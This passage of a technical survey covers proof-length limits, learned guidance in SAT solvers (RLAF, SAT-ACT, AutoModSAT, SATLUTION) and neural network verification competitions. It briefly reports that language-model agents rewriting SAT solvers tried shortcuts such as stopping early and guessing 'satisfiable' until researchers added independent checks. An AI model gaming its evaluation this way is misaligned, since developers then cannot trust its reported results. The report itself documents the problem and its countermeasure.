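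Cook and Reckhow proved that every proof system has hard formulas if and only if NP differs from coNP. If some system had a polynomial-length refutation of every unsatisfiable formula, each refutation would be a quickly checkable witness of unsatisfiability, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, every unsatisfiable formula has such a witness, and the program that checks the witnesses is a proof system with no hard formulas.

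Different proof systems may have different hard formulas. If a fast program can recognize the members of a family of unsatisfiable formulas, as it can for the pigeonhole formulas, then a proof system that accepts them as known contradictions can refute them all trivially. So even a proof that NP differs from coNP would not identify a particular safety property or conjecture that is hard in every system.

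Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, because P = NP implies NP = coNP. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to the problem and that he expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that other problems have seemed just as hopeless before.

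### Statements with long proofs even in strong systems

Strong systems provably need long proofs for one kind of statement, with no assumption about NP and coNP. Let T be a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. With n written in binary, the statement has about log n symbols, up to a constant factor. T can prove it for each n, at least by checking every string of at most n symbols.

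Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that every proof of Con(T, n) in T has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above 0. Pudlák later raised the bound to the order of n/(log n)² for proofs in which any object already shown to exist can be given a name, as he recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). When n = 10^30, n can be written in 100 binary digits, but n/(log₂ n)² is about 10^26.

The argument is a finite version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses a sentence D meaning "D has no proof in T with at most n symbols". If D had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts D, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, then, D has no proof that short and is true. But D has a fairly short derivation in T from Con(T, m), where m is polynomial in n. A very short proof of Con(T, m) would therefore give a proof of D with at most n symbols, which is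 impossible.

Pudlák also showed that in Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the shortest proofs of these statements are at most polynomial in n. This explains why Friedman's theorem doesn't settle NP versus coNP. A propositional version of Con(T, n) needs variables for every symbol of a possible proof, so the formula is longer than n, and Friedman's lower bound is no longer exponential in its length.

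The proof becomes much shorter if we add to T the axiom that T is consistent, meaning that Con(T, n) holds for every n. Con(T, 10^30) then follows by substituting the number into the axiom, which takes on the order of log n symbols instead of 10^26. T cannot prove this axiom, so anyone who relies on the short proof has to accept the axiom on other grounds.

Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function. One version of this *speed-up* has a simple proof. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, let A be a statement T cannot prove, and suppose there were a computable limit on how much adding A as an axiom could shorten proofs of T's theorems. For any statement B, "A or B" has a short proof in the stronger theory because it follows immediately from A. If "A or B" were also a theorem of T, T would have a proof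 of it within a computable length, so a program could determine whether T proves it by checking every string up to that length. But T proves "A or B" exactly when T with the added axiom "not A" proves B, and no program can decide in general what a consistent theory of this strength proves. So no such limit exists.

A prover that has to work in T cannot write a short proof of Con(T, 10^30), however well its search is guided. The same argument should apply to Lean's logic, with kernel computation counted as before. A learned prover can still suggest new axioms, but someone has to decide whether to believe them. Friedman's theorem concerns statements about proofs, and nobody has shown that an open Erdős problem or a claim about a neural network similarly lacks a short proof.

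Pudlák conjectures that these proofs become much longer in a weaker theory. If T can prove that a theory S is consistent, then S should have no polynomially long proofs of Con(T, n). *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if conjectures of this kind are true, any proof that would convince a sceptic who accepts only the weaker theory would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A proof of Pudlák's conjecture would show that NP differs from coNP, so it is probably far off. The conjecture also needs T to be more than slightly stronger than S. Pudlák gives an example, due to Pavel Hrubeš, in which T adds an axiom that S cannot prove, but S still has polynomially long proofs of Con(T, n).

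### Short proofs that are hard to find

Even when a short proof exists, finding it may take too long. A proof system is *automatable* if some program finds a proof of every provable statement in time polynomial in the length of the statement plus the length of its shortest proof. Such a program would take at most polynomially longer than reading the statement and writing down its shortest proof.

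Lean is not automatable unless P = NP. If a formula F has a satisfying assignment, a short Lean proof can show this by giving the assignment and computing that F is true under it. If F has no satisfying assignment, Lean has no proof that it does, assuming that Lean's logic is sound. A program that always found short Lean proofs quickly would therefore solve SAT quickly.

This argument fails for resolution, which can only prove that formulas are unsatisfiable, so Atserias and Müller built the formula G described earlier, which has a short refutation exactly when F is satisfiable. If G has size r, its shortest refutation has little more than r clauses when F is satisfiable and at least about 2^√r when it is not. For r = 10,000, these figures are roughly 10,000 and 2^100. Unless P = NP, even finding a refutation far longer than the shortest one is therefore too hard in the worst case.

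An earlier theorem of this type, by Ian Mertz and colleagues, assumed the now refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Atserias and Müller's main result doesn't. They also show that automating resolution in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, would require an algorithm that solves SAT about as fast. The SAT algorithm that refuted the hypothesis is much slower than that, so it doesn't affect this result. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor.

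In an older result that rests on cryptography, Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed that if extended Frege were automatable, one could break RSA encryption. Extended Frege has short proofs that an encrypted message cannot have two different values for, say, its last bit. Suppose the bit is 1. Substituting the secret message into one of these proofs gives a short refutation of the claim that the bit is 0. A codebreaker doesn't know the message and can't make the substitution, but an automatic prover would find a short refutation anyway. If the bit is 0, the claim is true and has no refutation, so running the prover on it would reveal the bit. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) cites work since 2020 proving that automating several other systems, both algebraic and geometric, is NP-hard.

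These theorems rule out only a program that succeeds on every statement with a short proof, and some kinds of short proof are easy to find. If a formula with n variables has a refutation of width w, a simple search can find one by deriving every clause of width at most w. This takes time n^(O(w)), which is polynomial for fixed w. A known algorithm finds tree-like refutations, which may use each derived clause only once, in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2 to a fixed power of a logarithm.

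A prover could also give its proofs in a stronger system than resolution. Atserias and Müller's theorem doesn't rule out a fast program that finds a reasonably short proof in such a system for every formula with a short resolution refutation. The main evidence against such a program is that it would solve parity games, a class of two-player games on networks, in polynomial time. That evidence is weak, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games already exists and a polynomial one may well follow.

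## Experiments with learned guidance in SAT solvers

Haken's theorem limits every basic CDCL solver, but only on formulas whose refutations are all long. On other formulas, a solver may run far longer than the shortest refutation requires. Since 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to reduce this excess, and more recently they have begun using language models to rewrite the solvers' code. Many of the experiments use formulas of increasing size from the same family to test whether the improvements hold as the formulas grow.

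### The solver's choices

Most CDCL solvers choose the unassigned variable with the highest *activity score* to guess next. They raise a variable's score whenever it takes part in a conflict and let old contributions fade. Another rule sets the value to try first.

The solver also has to decide which learned clauses to delete, because keeping them all slows propagation and fills memory. It also has to decide when to restart, dropping its current guesses but keeping its learned clauses.

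A bad choice at any of these points wastes time but cannot cause a wrong answer, because every learned clause follows from the formula whatever the solver guessed. A network can therefore guide a solver without anyone having to trust the network.

NeuroSAT, the first well-known network in this field, worked without a solver. Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced it in 2018 and trained it to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. It is a *graph neural network*, which passes information along the edges of a graph. Such predictions come with no guarantee, and their accuracy drops quickly on larger formulas, as Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*.

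In 2019, Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner put a similar network inside a CDCL solver. Their system, NeuroCore, predicts which variables belong to an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. It periodically overwrites the activity scores to steer the solver towards those variables. However, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) point out in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback* that in Selsam and Bjørner's later experiments, a trained network helped barely more than one with random weights.

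NeuroBack, from 2024, runs its network only once, before the search starts. Some variables have the same value in every satisfying assignment, and NeuroBack predicts these values so that the solver can try them first. It was one of the few learned methods to reduce actual running time on large industrial formulas.

### From a formula to a decision

Tönshoff and Grohe's system, RLAF, also runs its network once per formula. It turns the four clauses from the earlier example, (x ∨ y), (x ∨ ¬y), (¬x ∨ z) and (¬x ∨ ¬z), into a graph with ten nodes, one for each of the six literals and four clauses. Eight edges connect the clauses to their literals, and three more connect x, y and z to their negations.

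The network first computes a vector of 256 numbers for each node from the node's number of edges. It then runs ten rounds of message passing. In each round, it updates every clause's vector using the average of the clause's literal vectors. It then updates every literal's vector using the average of the vectors of the clauses containing it and the vector of its negation. After a few rounds, the vector for y also reflects z, although no clause contains both variables. Finally, the network combines each variable's two literal vectors into two numbers. One sets a positive weight w, and the other a preferred value.

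The solver Glucose normally adds the same amount, Δ, to the activity of every variable in a conflict. RLAF multiplies this amount by the variable's weight, w, so the increase becomes w × Δ. If x has weight 2, y has weight 1 and they take part in the same conflicts, x always has twice the score of y, so the solver guesses x first. It starts with the preferred value for x but may switch to the other value later.

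Nobody knows the ideal weights, so RLAF learns from the solver's own cost. In each training round, it takes 100 formulas, samples 40 sets of weights and values for each, and runs the solver with every set. A run's score is

(average decisions on this formula − decisions in this run) / standard deviation,

where a decision is one guess. If four runs take 100, 200, 300 and 400 decisions, their scores are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training then makes the choices behind positive scores more likely. After 2,000 rounds, or eight million solver runs, training is complete. This takes one to two days on a single machine because the training formulas are small.

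One pass through the network takes between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds. Classical solvers often make more than 10,000 decisions per second, so consulting the network before each decision would turn one second of search into at least 200 seconds. A single pass at the start adds negligible time on hard formulas.

### How far perfect guidance could go

Under the ideal conditions that Buss and Nordström describe, CDCL can match resolution up to a polynomial factor. The proof shows that a perfect guide could go through the shortest refutation and make the solver *absorb* each clause in turn. The solver has absorbed a clause if, whenever all but one of the clause's literals are false, propagation makes the last one true or reaches a conflict.

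Suppose the refutation next derives A ∨ B from A ∨ v and B ∨ ¬v, both of which the solver has already absorbed. The guide makes the solver guess that every literal in A ∨ B is false. Propagation then makes v both true and false, so the solver reaches a conflict and learns a clause. It restarts and repeats this until it has absorbed A ∨ B, which takes at most polynomially many conflicts. The last step of the refutation combines some variable with its negation. Once the solver has absorbed both, propagation reaches a contradiction without any guesses.

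Even with this guide, a solver's run on an unsatisfiable formula cannot be shorter than the formula's shortest resolution refutation. This limit does not apply to satisfiable formulas, where a solver that always guesses the right value needs at most one decision per variable and never reaches a conflict.

RLAF's results show how far current guidance is from both ideals. Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for each of three families, using 20,000 formulas each: random 3-SAT with 200 variables, the problem of colouring random graphs of 300 vertices with three colours, and attacks on a cipher with 22 bits of help. They then tested the networks on harder formulas. The table gives the changes for Glucose in average decisions and average running time, including the network's time. (They counted decisions, not conflicts.)

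| Test formulas | Satisfiable: decisions | Satisfiable: time | Unsatisfiable: decisions | Unsatisfiable: time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT, 300 variables | −65% | −72% | −30% | −47% |
| 3-SAT, 350 variables | −49% | −61% | −14% | −37% |
| 3-SAT, 400 variables | −54% | −69% | −6% | −41% |
| Colouring, 400 vertices | −55% | −39% | −51% | −59% |
| Colouring, 500 vertices | −57% | −60% | −21% | −30% |
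| Colouring, 600 vertices | −44% | −54% | −9% | −20% |
| Cipher, 20 bits of help | none tested | none tested | −93% | −87% |
| Cipher, 15 bits of help | none tested | none tested | −72% | −76% |
| Cipher, 10 bits of help | none tested | none tested | −60% | −60% |

Guidance cut decisions by roughly half on satisfiable formulas of every size tested. At 400 variables, the guided solver still made 4.4 million decisions on average, about 11,000 times as many as a perfect guesser would need.

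On unsatisfiable formulas, the saving in decisions shrank as the formulas got harder. As the number of variables in 3-SAT formulas rose from 300 to 400, Glucose's decisions increased 30-fold without guidance and 41-fold with it, though the guided solver started from a lower count. The saving in running time shrank less, perhaps because the guided solver learned fewer or shorter clauses.

A second solver, March, refuted the 400-variable formulas in 27 seconds on average, compared with 1,113 seconds for guided Glucose. March specializes in random formulas, and instead of learning clauses it examines the consequences of each candidate guess before choosing one. Its search, like Glucose's, corresponds to a resolution refutation, so refutations much shorter than those guided Glucose found probably exist.

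A more likely explanation is that random formulas contain little that a network can use. In nearly all the unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas used for training, the core that solvers extracted contained every variable, so there was no small contradictory region for the network to identify. Guidance didn't speed up March on these formulas either. In the colouring and cipher formulas, by contrast, most of the variables with high weights belonged to the core. On unsatisfiable colouring problems, guidance cut March's decisions by 44, 40 and 39 per cent at the three sizes, which is close to a constant factor.

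### Do the savings last?

RLAF's training data included no large formulas, which may be one reason its networks' advantage faded. Other methods give the solver different information but have the same problem.

Eriksson and colleagues train a network to predict only the order in which the solver should first consider the variables. They use this order to set the initial activity scores in two solvers, MiniSat and CaDiCaL, and leave the rest to the solvers' own rules. After training on 9,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the network sometimes cut propagations by more than half on formulas with up to 200 variables. The benefit faded quickly on larger formulas. On an ordinary processor, running the network was worthwhile only above about 150 variables, so the useful range was narrow.

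On a mixed set of harder generated formulas, learned guidance reduced CaDiCaL's propagations by 10 to 20 per cent on the easier of these, but gave no clear gain on those that took more than about 100,000 propagations. It gave MiniSat no benefit.

Part of the reason may be that a good start matters less in a long search. In a preliminary experiment, Eriksson and colleagues forced CaDiCaL to begin with each of 50 variables in turn. Starting with the best variable instead of the median one sped up the search by 63 per cent on a random formula with 150 variables, 13 per cent with 200 and 6 per cent with 250. They also suspected that the solver's own rules soon overwrite the suggested variable order, so they tried restoring it after every restart in MiniSat. This slowed the search on larger formulas. The order came from earlier runs on the same formulas, so poor prediction cannot explain the slowdown.

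*SAT-ACT*, by Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), guides the solver during the search as well as at the start. To create training data, they stop CaDiCaL at a decision, try both values of up to eight variables, and let the solver continue from each choice. One choice counts as better than another if, for example, its run needs no more conflicts, propagations, decisions or restarts, and fewer of at least one. If the evidence is mixed, they leave the pair unranked. A network learns to rank the choices, and the solver uses it at most three or five times per run.

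The test covered three families of generated formulas. SR consists of random formulas, while CA and PS imitate the structure of industrial ones. Each family had 16,000 training formulas with 40 to 200 variables. The next table gives the change in total conflicts compared with plain CaDiCaL. The last column gives results for the same networks on larger formulas, with up to 400 variables for SR and CA and 300 for PS.

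| Family | Satisfiable, 5 calls | Unsatisfiable, 5 calls | All, 3 calls | Larger formulas, 3 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR | −51% | −37% | −38% | −28% |
| CA | −18% | −24% | −11% | −4% |
| PS | −59% | −29% | −33% | −4% |

The gains were larger on satisfiable formulas in two of the three families, and they shrank on larger formulas in all three. On PS, the median large formula still needed about half as many propagations as before, but total conflicts hardly changed because a few very hard formulas account for most of them, and the network barely helped on those.

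The same experiment also tested RLAF and NeuroCore in CaDiCaL. RLAF cut conflicts by 20 to 27 per cent across the three families, and NeuroCore, with five calls, cut them by 6 to 38 per cent. SAT-ACT did best on SR and PS, and RLAF did best on CA. These reductions did not save time on the smaller formulas, many of which CaDiCaL solves in milliseconds, whereas five calls to SAT-ACT's network take 69 to 101 milliseconds.

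### Competition formulas

The annual SAT Competition is a harder test. Its main track has 400 formulas from industry, mathematics and other sources, and solvers get 5,000 seconds for each. SAT-ACT, from Beihang University, trained two networks on formulas from the 2017 to 2022 competitions and tested them on all 1,200 from 2023 to 2025.

One was a version of SAT-ACT's network. The other belongs to PASAT, a successor to NeuroCore that Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs*. PASAT predicts the core once, before the search, and uses the prediction to adjust Glucose's activity scores at intervals. Its network takes into account that reversing the sign of every literal in a formula leaves the variables in the core unchanged.

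| Solver | Solved, all | Solved, satisfiable | Solved, unsatisfiable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose | 379 | 169 | 210 |
| Glucose with PASAT | 407 | 181 | 226 |
| CaDiCaL | 768 | 397 | 371 |
| CaDiCaL with SAT-ACT | 773 | 393 | 380 |

PASAT gained 28 solved formulas and SAT-ACT only five, perhaps because SAT-ACT's base solver was stronger and left less to improve. Plain CaDiCaL solved nearly twice as many formulas as guided Glucose, so choosing a better solver mattered more than adding a network.

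Both networks helped more on unsatisfiable formulas, unlike in most of the results on generated families. SAT-ACT solved four fewer satisfiable formulas than plain CaDiCaL. Across all formulas, it solved 21 that CaDiCaL did not but missed 16 that CaDiCaL solved, and the net gain of five could easily be chance. The time saved is better evidence that the guidance helped. On the 752 formulas that both versions solved, SAT-ACT cut total running time by 10 per cent, even counting the waits of about ten seconds per call to the network. It was faster on 448 and slower on 304.

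Eriksson and colleagues found no significant improvement on the 2024 competition formulas with either of their solvers, although they had trained the networks on formulas from earlier competitions. The competition results include solved formulas and running times but not conflicts, so it's unclear how much the networks reduced the search.

### Language models that rewrite solvers

A language model can change a solver's own rules, which networks that score variables leave in place. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, wrote a simplified solver based on MiniSat and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite seven of its functions. These control restarts, activity scores for variables and clauses, the values to try first and the timing of clause deletion. Their system, AutoModSAT, keeps a new version if it runs faster on the target family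 of problems.

One of the new rules changes how restarts work. The original function always drops every guess. The rewritten one compares the quality of recent learned clauses with a longer-term average and, depending on the result, drops all the guesses, about half of them, or only the latest.

Across 11 families, average penalized running time (which counts an unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds) was about 40 per cent lower than with the starting solver. The largest improvement was on register-allocation problems from compilers, where the starting solver finished about six of the 20 formulas, the new one finished 18, and the leading solver Kissat finished four. These comparisons favour AutoModSAT because the search for new rules used the same formulas. In separate tests, the new solvers also worked well on other formulas from the same family but, as expected, did less well on other families.

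Ordinary tuning sometimes did better than AutoModSAT. On a family of formulas called Zamkeller, AutoModSAT cut the average from 3,473 to 2,053 seconds, while automatic tuning of Kissat's settings cut Kissat's average from 2,219 to 488 seconds. Nearly all of Kissat's improvement came from switching off one simplification step. The main results don't separate satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas or include conflict counts.

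SATLUTION, which Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, rewrites entire solvers. It began with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. Over 70 cycles, Claude models planned changes, edited the code and received the results on that year's 400 formulas. The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which were not used in its development. On the same machines, the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The new solver also had lower average penalized times on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The process used about 90,000 CPU-hours and cost less than $20,000.

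The agents mostly improved performance on unsatisfiable formulas when their feedback emphasized the number of formulas solved, but shifted to satisfiable ones when it included penalized running time. A difference between the two kinds of formula in the final results can therefore reflect what the developers rewarded as well as any limit from proof theory.

Rewriting a solver's code can also break its guarantee of correctness. In early experiments without fixed rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. Yu and colleagues therefore checked every satisfying assignment and passed every refutation to an independent proof checker before measuring speed. People also had to fix some errors and, in later stages, suggest the broader strategy.

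### Beyond resolution

The networks described here change the order of the search but add no new variables, so a basic CDCL solver that uses them still needs at least as many steps on the pigeonhole formula as Haken's bound requires.

RLAF's variable weights have no effect on the pigeonhole formula. Renumbering the pigeons or the holes leaves the formula unchanged, and such a renumbering can turn any variable p(i,j) into any other. Since RLAF's network takes only the graph's structure as input, it has to give every variable the same weight. Equal weights multiply every activity score by the same number, which doesn't change their order. Tönshoff and Grohe acknowledge that networks of this type cannot distinguish the elements of highly symmetric patterns.

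Symmetry can, however, make the refutation much shorter. If the pigeons could all have separate holes, one could renumber them so that each sits in a higher-numbered hole than the one before. A solver may therefore add clauses that require this order. Pigeon 2 must then be in hole 2 or higher, pigeon 3 in hole 3 or higher, and pigeon n + 1 in hole n + 1 or higher, but there are only n holes. Resolution has no short derivation of all the added clauses, since such a derivation would give a short refutation of the original formula. The solver can safely add them without deriving them because, if the original formula had a solution, it would also have one that satisfied the added clauses.

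SATLUTION comes closest to a learned system that uses this kind of reasoning. Its agents built symmetry breaking into their solvers, and Yu and colleagues report that it helped with some hard, structured formulas. But the agents took the method from BreakID, a human-written program that was already part of one of the five starting solvers. The researchers couldn't measure the effect of symmetry breaking separately because the changes to the solvers were too entangled.

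Neither AutoModSAT's seven functions nor the networks provide a way to define new variables. None of these systems has produced short refutations of a resolution-hard family by inventing a definition, as Cook did for the pigeonhole formula, or by discovering its own symmetry method.

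## Experiments with learned guidance in neural network verifiers

Neural network verifiers search by splitting a problem into cases, much as SAT solvers do, and researchers have tried to speed them up with learned guidance too. For one small family of networks, we can count exactly how many cases a standard proof needs. The number doesn't depend on the order of the splits, so no guide can reduce it.

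### Relax, bound, split

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Its two ReLU units compute

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0),

and its output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5.

The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, a and b are each at most 4, so y is at least −8. This bound is too loose because it allows a and b to both be 4 at once, which never happens.

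Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ solves the problem. If the sum is positive or zero, then b = 0. If it is negative or zero, then a = 0. In both cases y is at least −4, which is above −5, so the property holds.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary. Suppose a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. Its output r then satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

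These three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains every possible input-output pair. Replacing the unit by its triangle is the standard *relaxation*. In the toy network, with z = x₁ + x₂, the relaxation gives a ≤ (z + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − z)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, which proves that y is at least −4 without any split.

In deeper networks the slack in the triangles builds up from layer to layer, so a verifier usually needs both bounding and splitting. Branch and bound alternates between them. When the bound doesn't settle a case, the verifier splits on a unit whose input could have either sign. That unit is linear in each of the two new cases, which makes their bounds tighter. A unit whose input cannot change sign over the allowed inputs is *stable* and never needs a split. With m unstable units there are at most 2^m cases, since a network with every sign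 fixed is linear and linear programming can bound it exactly.

The finished tree of cases is a proof only if each leaf has a bound that a checker can confirm. A leaf's certificate is a list of multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. In the first case above, a counterexample would have to satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5, but adding x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. The checker only has to do this kind of arithmetic and confirm that each split covers both signs.

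For a given relaxation, the size of the smallest tree limits a verifier in the same way that the length of the shortest resolution refutation limits a CDCL solver. Better splits bring the verifier's tree closer to that minimum size, and better bounds can reduce the minimum.

### Learned splits

A split on an unimportant unit doubles the work without improving the bound on either half. *Strong branching* is a careful but slow rule from integer programming for avoiding such splits. It tries every available split, computes the resulting bounds and keeps the best split. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, using the network being verified as the input graph.

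On various convolutional networks, the learned rule roughly halved both the number of cases and the running time compared with the best hand-designed rule. A rule trained on small networks did about as well on larger ones. Halving the number of cases in a binary tree removes only about one level, though, so if each additional hard unit doubles the number of cases, the learned rule lets the verifier handle one more such unit in the same time.

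Hand-designed rules soon performed about as well as learned ones. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes one such rule, which needs no training and uses bounds that are quick to compute to estimate how much each split would help.

In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) apply learning to cases where a user has many related questions about one network, which gives learning a natural advantage. Their guide starts from demonstrations and improves by reinforcement learning, so experience with earlier questions informs the splits on later ones. It substantially reduced average time and iterations compared with modern hand-designed rules.

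### Bounds fitted by gradient ascent

A different kind of learning has had more influence on the leading verifiers. To bound a network's output from below, a verifier needs a straight line under some of the network's unstable units. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, because max(z, 0) is at least αz whatever the sign of z. The best α depends on the rest of the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN finds good values by gradient ascent, which is the method used to train networks with the sign reversed. A poor value loosens the bound but never makes it false, so the bound's correctness doesn't depend on the optimizer.

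The β in the name stands for additional parameters that include the splits in the same calculation. *Beta-CROWN* reports that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times as fast as versions that call a linear programming solver for each case. Much of the speedup comes from graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

The verifier's developers have kept improving the bounds. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a case. The developers report that this reduced the problem size and total running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a control system (described in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

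For units other than ReLUs, the verifier must also choose where to split, since zero is no longer the natural place. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, calculate good split points in advance and store them in a lookup table. Together with a new rule for choosing which unit to split, this raised the share of properties proved for a small network with sine units from 4 to 60 per cent.

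α,β-CROWN fits its parameters afresh for every problem, so it doesn't learn from experience as Lu and Kumar's guide does. Its gains are nevertheless larger than the factor of two from learned splits, though the comparisons use different baselines and networks.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

α,β-CROWN has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021. In the main track of the latest one, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2025 total was 2,575, but on 16 benchmarks instead of 24, so the two totals don't measure progress. The table gives the winner's 2026 results on some of the benchmarks, with average time limits where the organizers published only a total.

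| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone control | 275 | about 27 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
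| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now complete all 186 checks, each within two minutes.

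The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network in the table, but some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so most units may have been stable. The drone-control networks are tiny, yet PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of their 68 true properties. Bunel and colleagues point out that difficulty also depends on how much the input may vary. Properties that allow a moderate amount of variation tend to be the hardest. With very little variation, nearly every unit is stable and the proof is short. A wide range of inputs often contains a counterexample, which a quick attack may find.

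Splitting and tighter bounds account for most of the proofs. As a baseline, the organizers entered SuperSimple, a tool that looks for a counterexample, computes bounds once by standard methods and never splits. It proved 544 properties, just over a quarter of the winner's total. (It ran on ordinary processors, and gave some wrong answers on one benchmark.)

None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions a trained network that chooses the splits. However, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It settled 3,108 properties, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no incorrect answers. Like the language models that rewrite SAT solvers, Claude Code worked on the whole program instead of one decision inside it.

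The sentence classifiers come closest to the language models that many people worry about. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A much larger language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verification covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

### Verdicts without proofs

Verifiers must supply any counterexample they report, which the organizers check by running it through the network, but they supply nothing to check when they report that a property holds. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The results don't show whether ACT found better proofs or made mistakes. False claims are hard to expose on this benchmark because its designers had already removed inputs for which they could find an attack. ACT gave ten incorrect answers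 on other benchmarks.

Verifiers have made such mistakes in other tests. One benchmark includes properties with planted counterexamples that standard attacks are likely to miss. On that benchmark, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one.

Rounding errors add to the uncertainty, because most of the theory assumes exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another. They counted 62 incorrect or unsupported answers when they required counterexamples to work exactly on the competition's machines. Allowing an error of one millionth made more counterexamples valid and raised the total to 495. One tool that relies on sampling accounted for most of both totals.

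Proofs that a separate program can check would settle many of these disputes. Some verifiers already produce them, including the one whose proofs Isac and colleagues shortened. The competition doesn't require them yet, though Ladner and colleagues describe doing so as a longer-term goal. Producing a proof is practical only if the tree of cases is small enough.

### A network that needs an enormous tree

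The following argument is original and unpublished. It adapts an integer program that Robert Jeroslow used in 1974 to show that branch and bound can take exponential time on a trivial problem. The task is to find n zeros and ones that add up to n/2, where n is odd.

Take n inputs, each between 0 and 1, with n odd, and let

f(x) = Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) + |Σ xᵢ − n/2|.

A small ReLU network can compute f, because min(x, 1 − x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) and |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The task is to prove that f is always greater than 0.

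A person can do this in a few lines by rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The total distance the inputs move is the first term of f, which we can call D. The rounded inputs add up to a whole number, which differs from n/2 by at least 1/2. The original inputs' sum is within D of that whole number, so it differs from n/2 by at least 1/2 − D. Therefore f is at least D + (1/2 − D) = 1/2.

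A verifier that uses the triangle relaxation replaces each ReLU with a triangle of allowed outputs. The input to the unit ReLU(2x − 1) ranges from −1 to 1, so the top edge of its triangle is (2x − 1 + 1)/2 = x. The relaxation therefore allows the unit to output x, which makes x − ReLU(2x − 1) equal to 0 for any x. With every input at 1/2, the true value of the first term is n/2, but the relaxation allows 0. The true value of the second term is 0 there, so the verifier's lower bound on f is 0.

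Splitting on one of these units gives two cases. If x is at most 1/2, the min term is exactly x, so it can still be 0, but only at x = 0. If x is at least 1/2, the term is exactly 1 − x, so it can be 0 only at x = 1.

Suppose that, after some splits, p inputs are in the lower half of their range and q in the upper half. Set the first group to 0 and the second to 1. The other n − p − q inputs can take any value without adding to the relaxed first term. They can bring the total to exactly n/2 as long as

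0 ≤ n/2 − q ≤ n − p − q,

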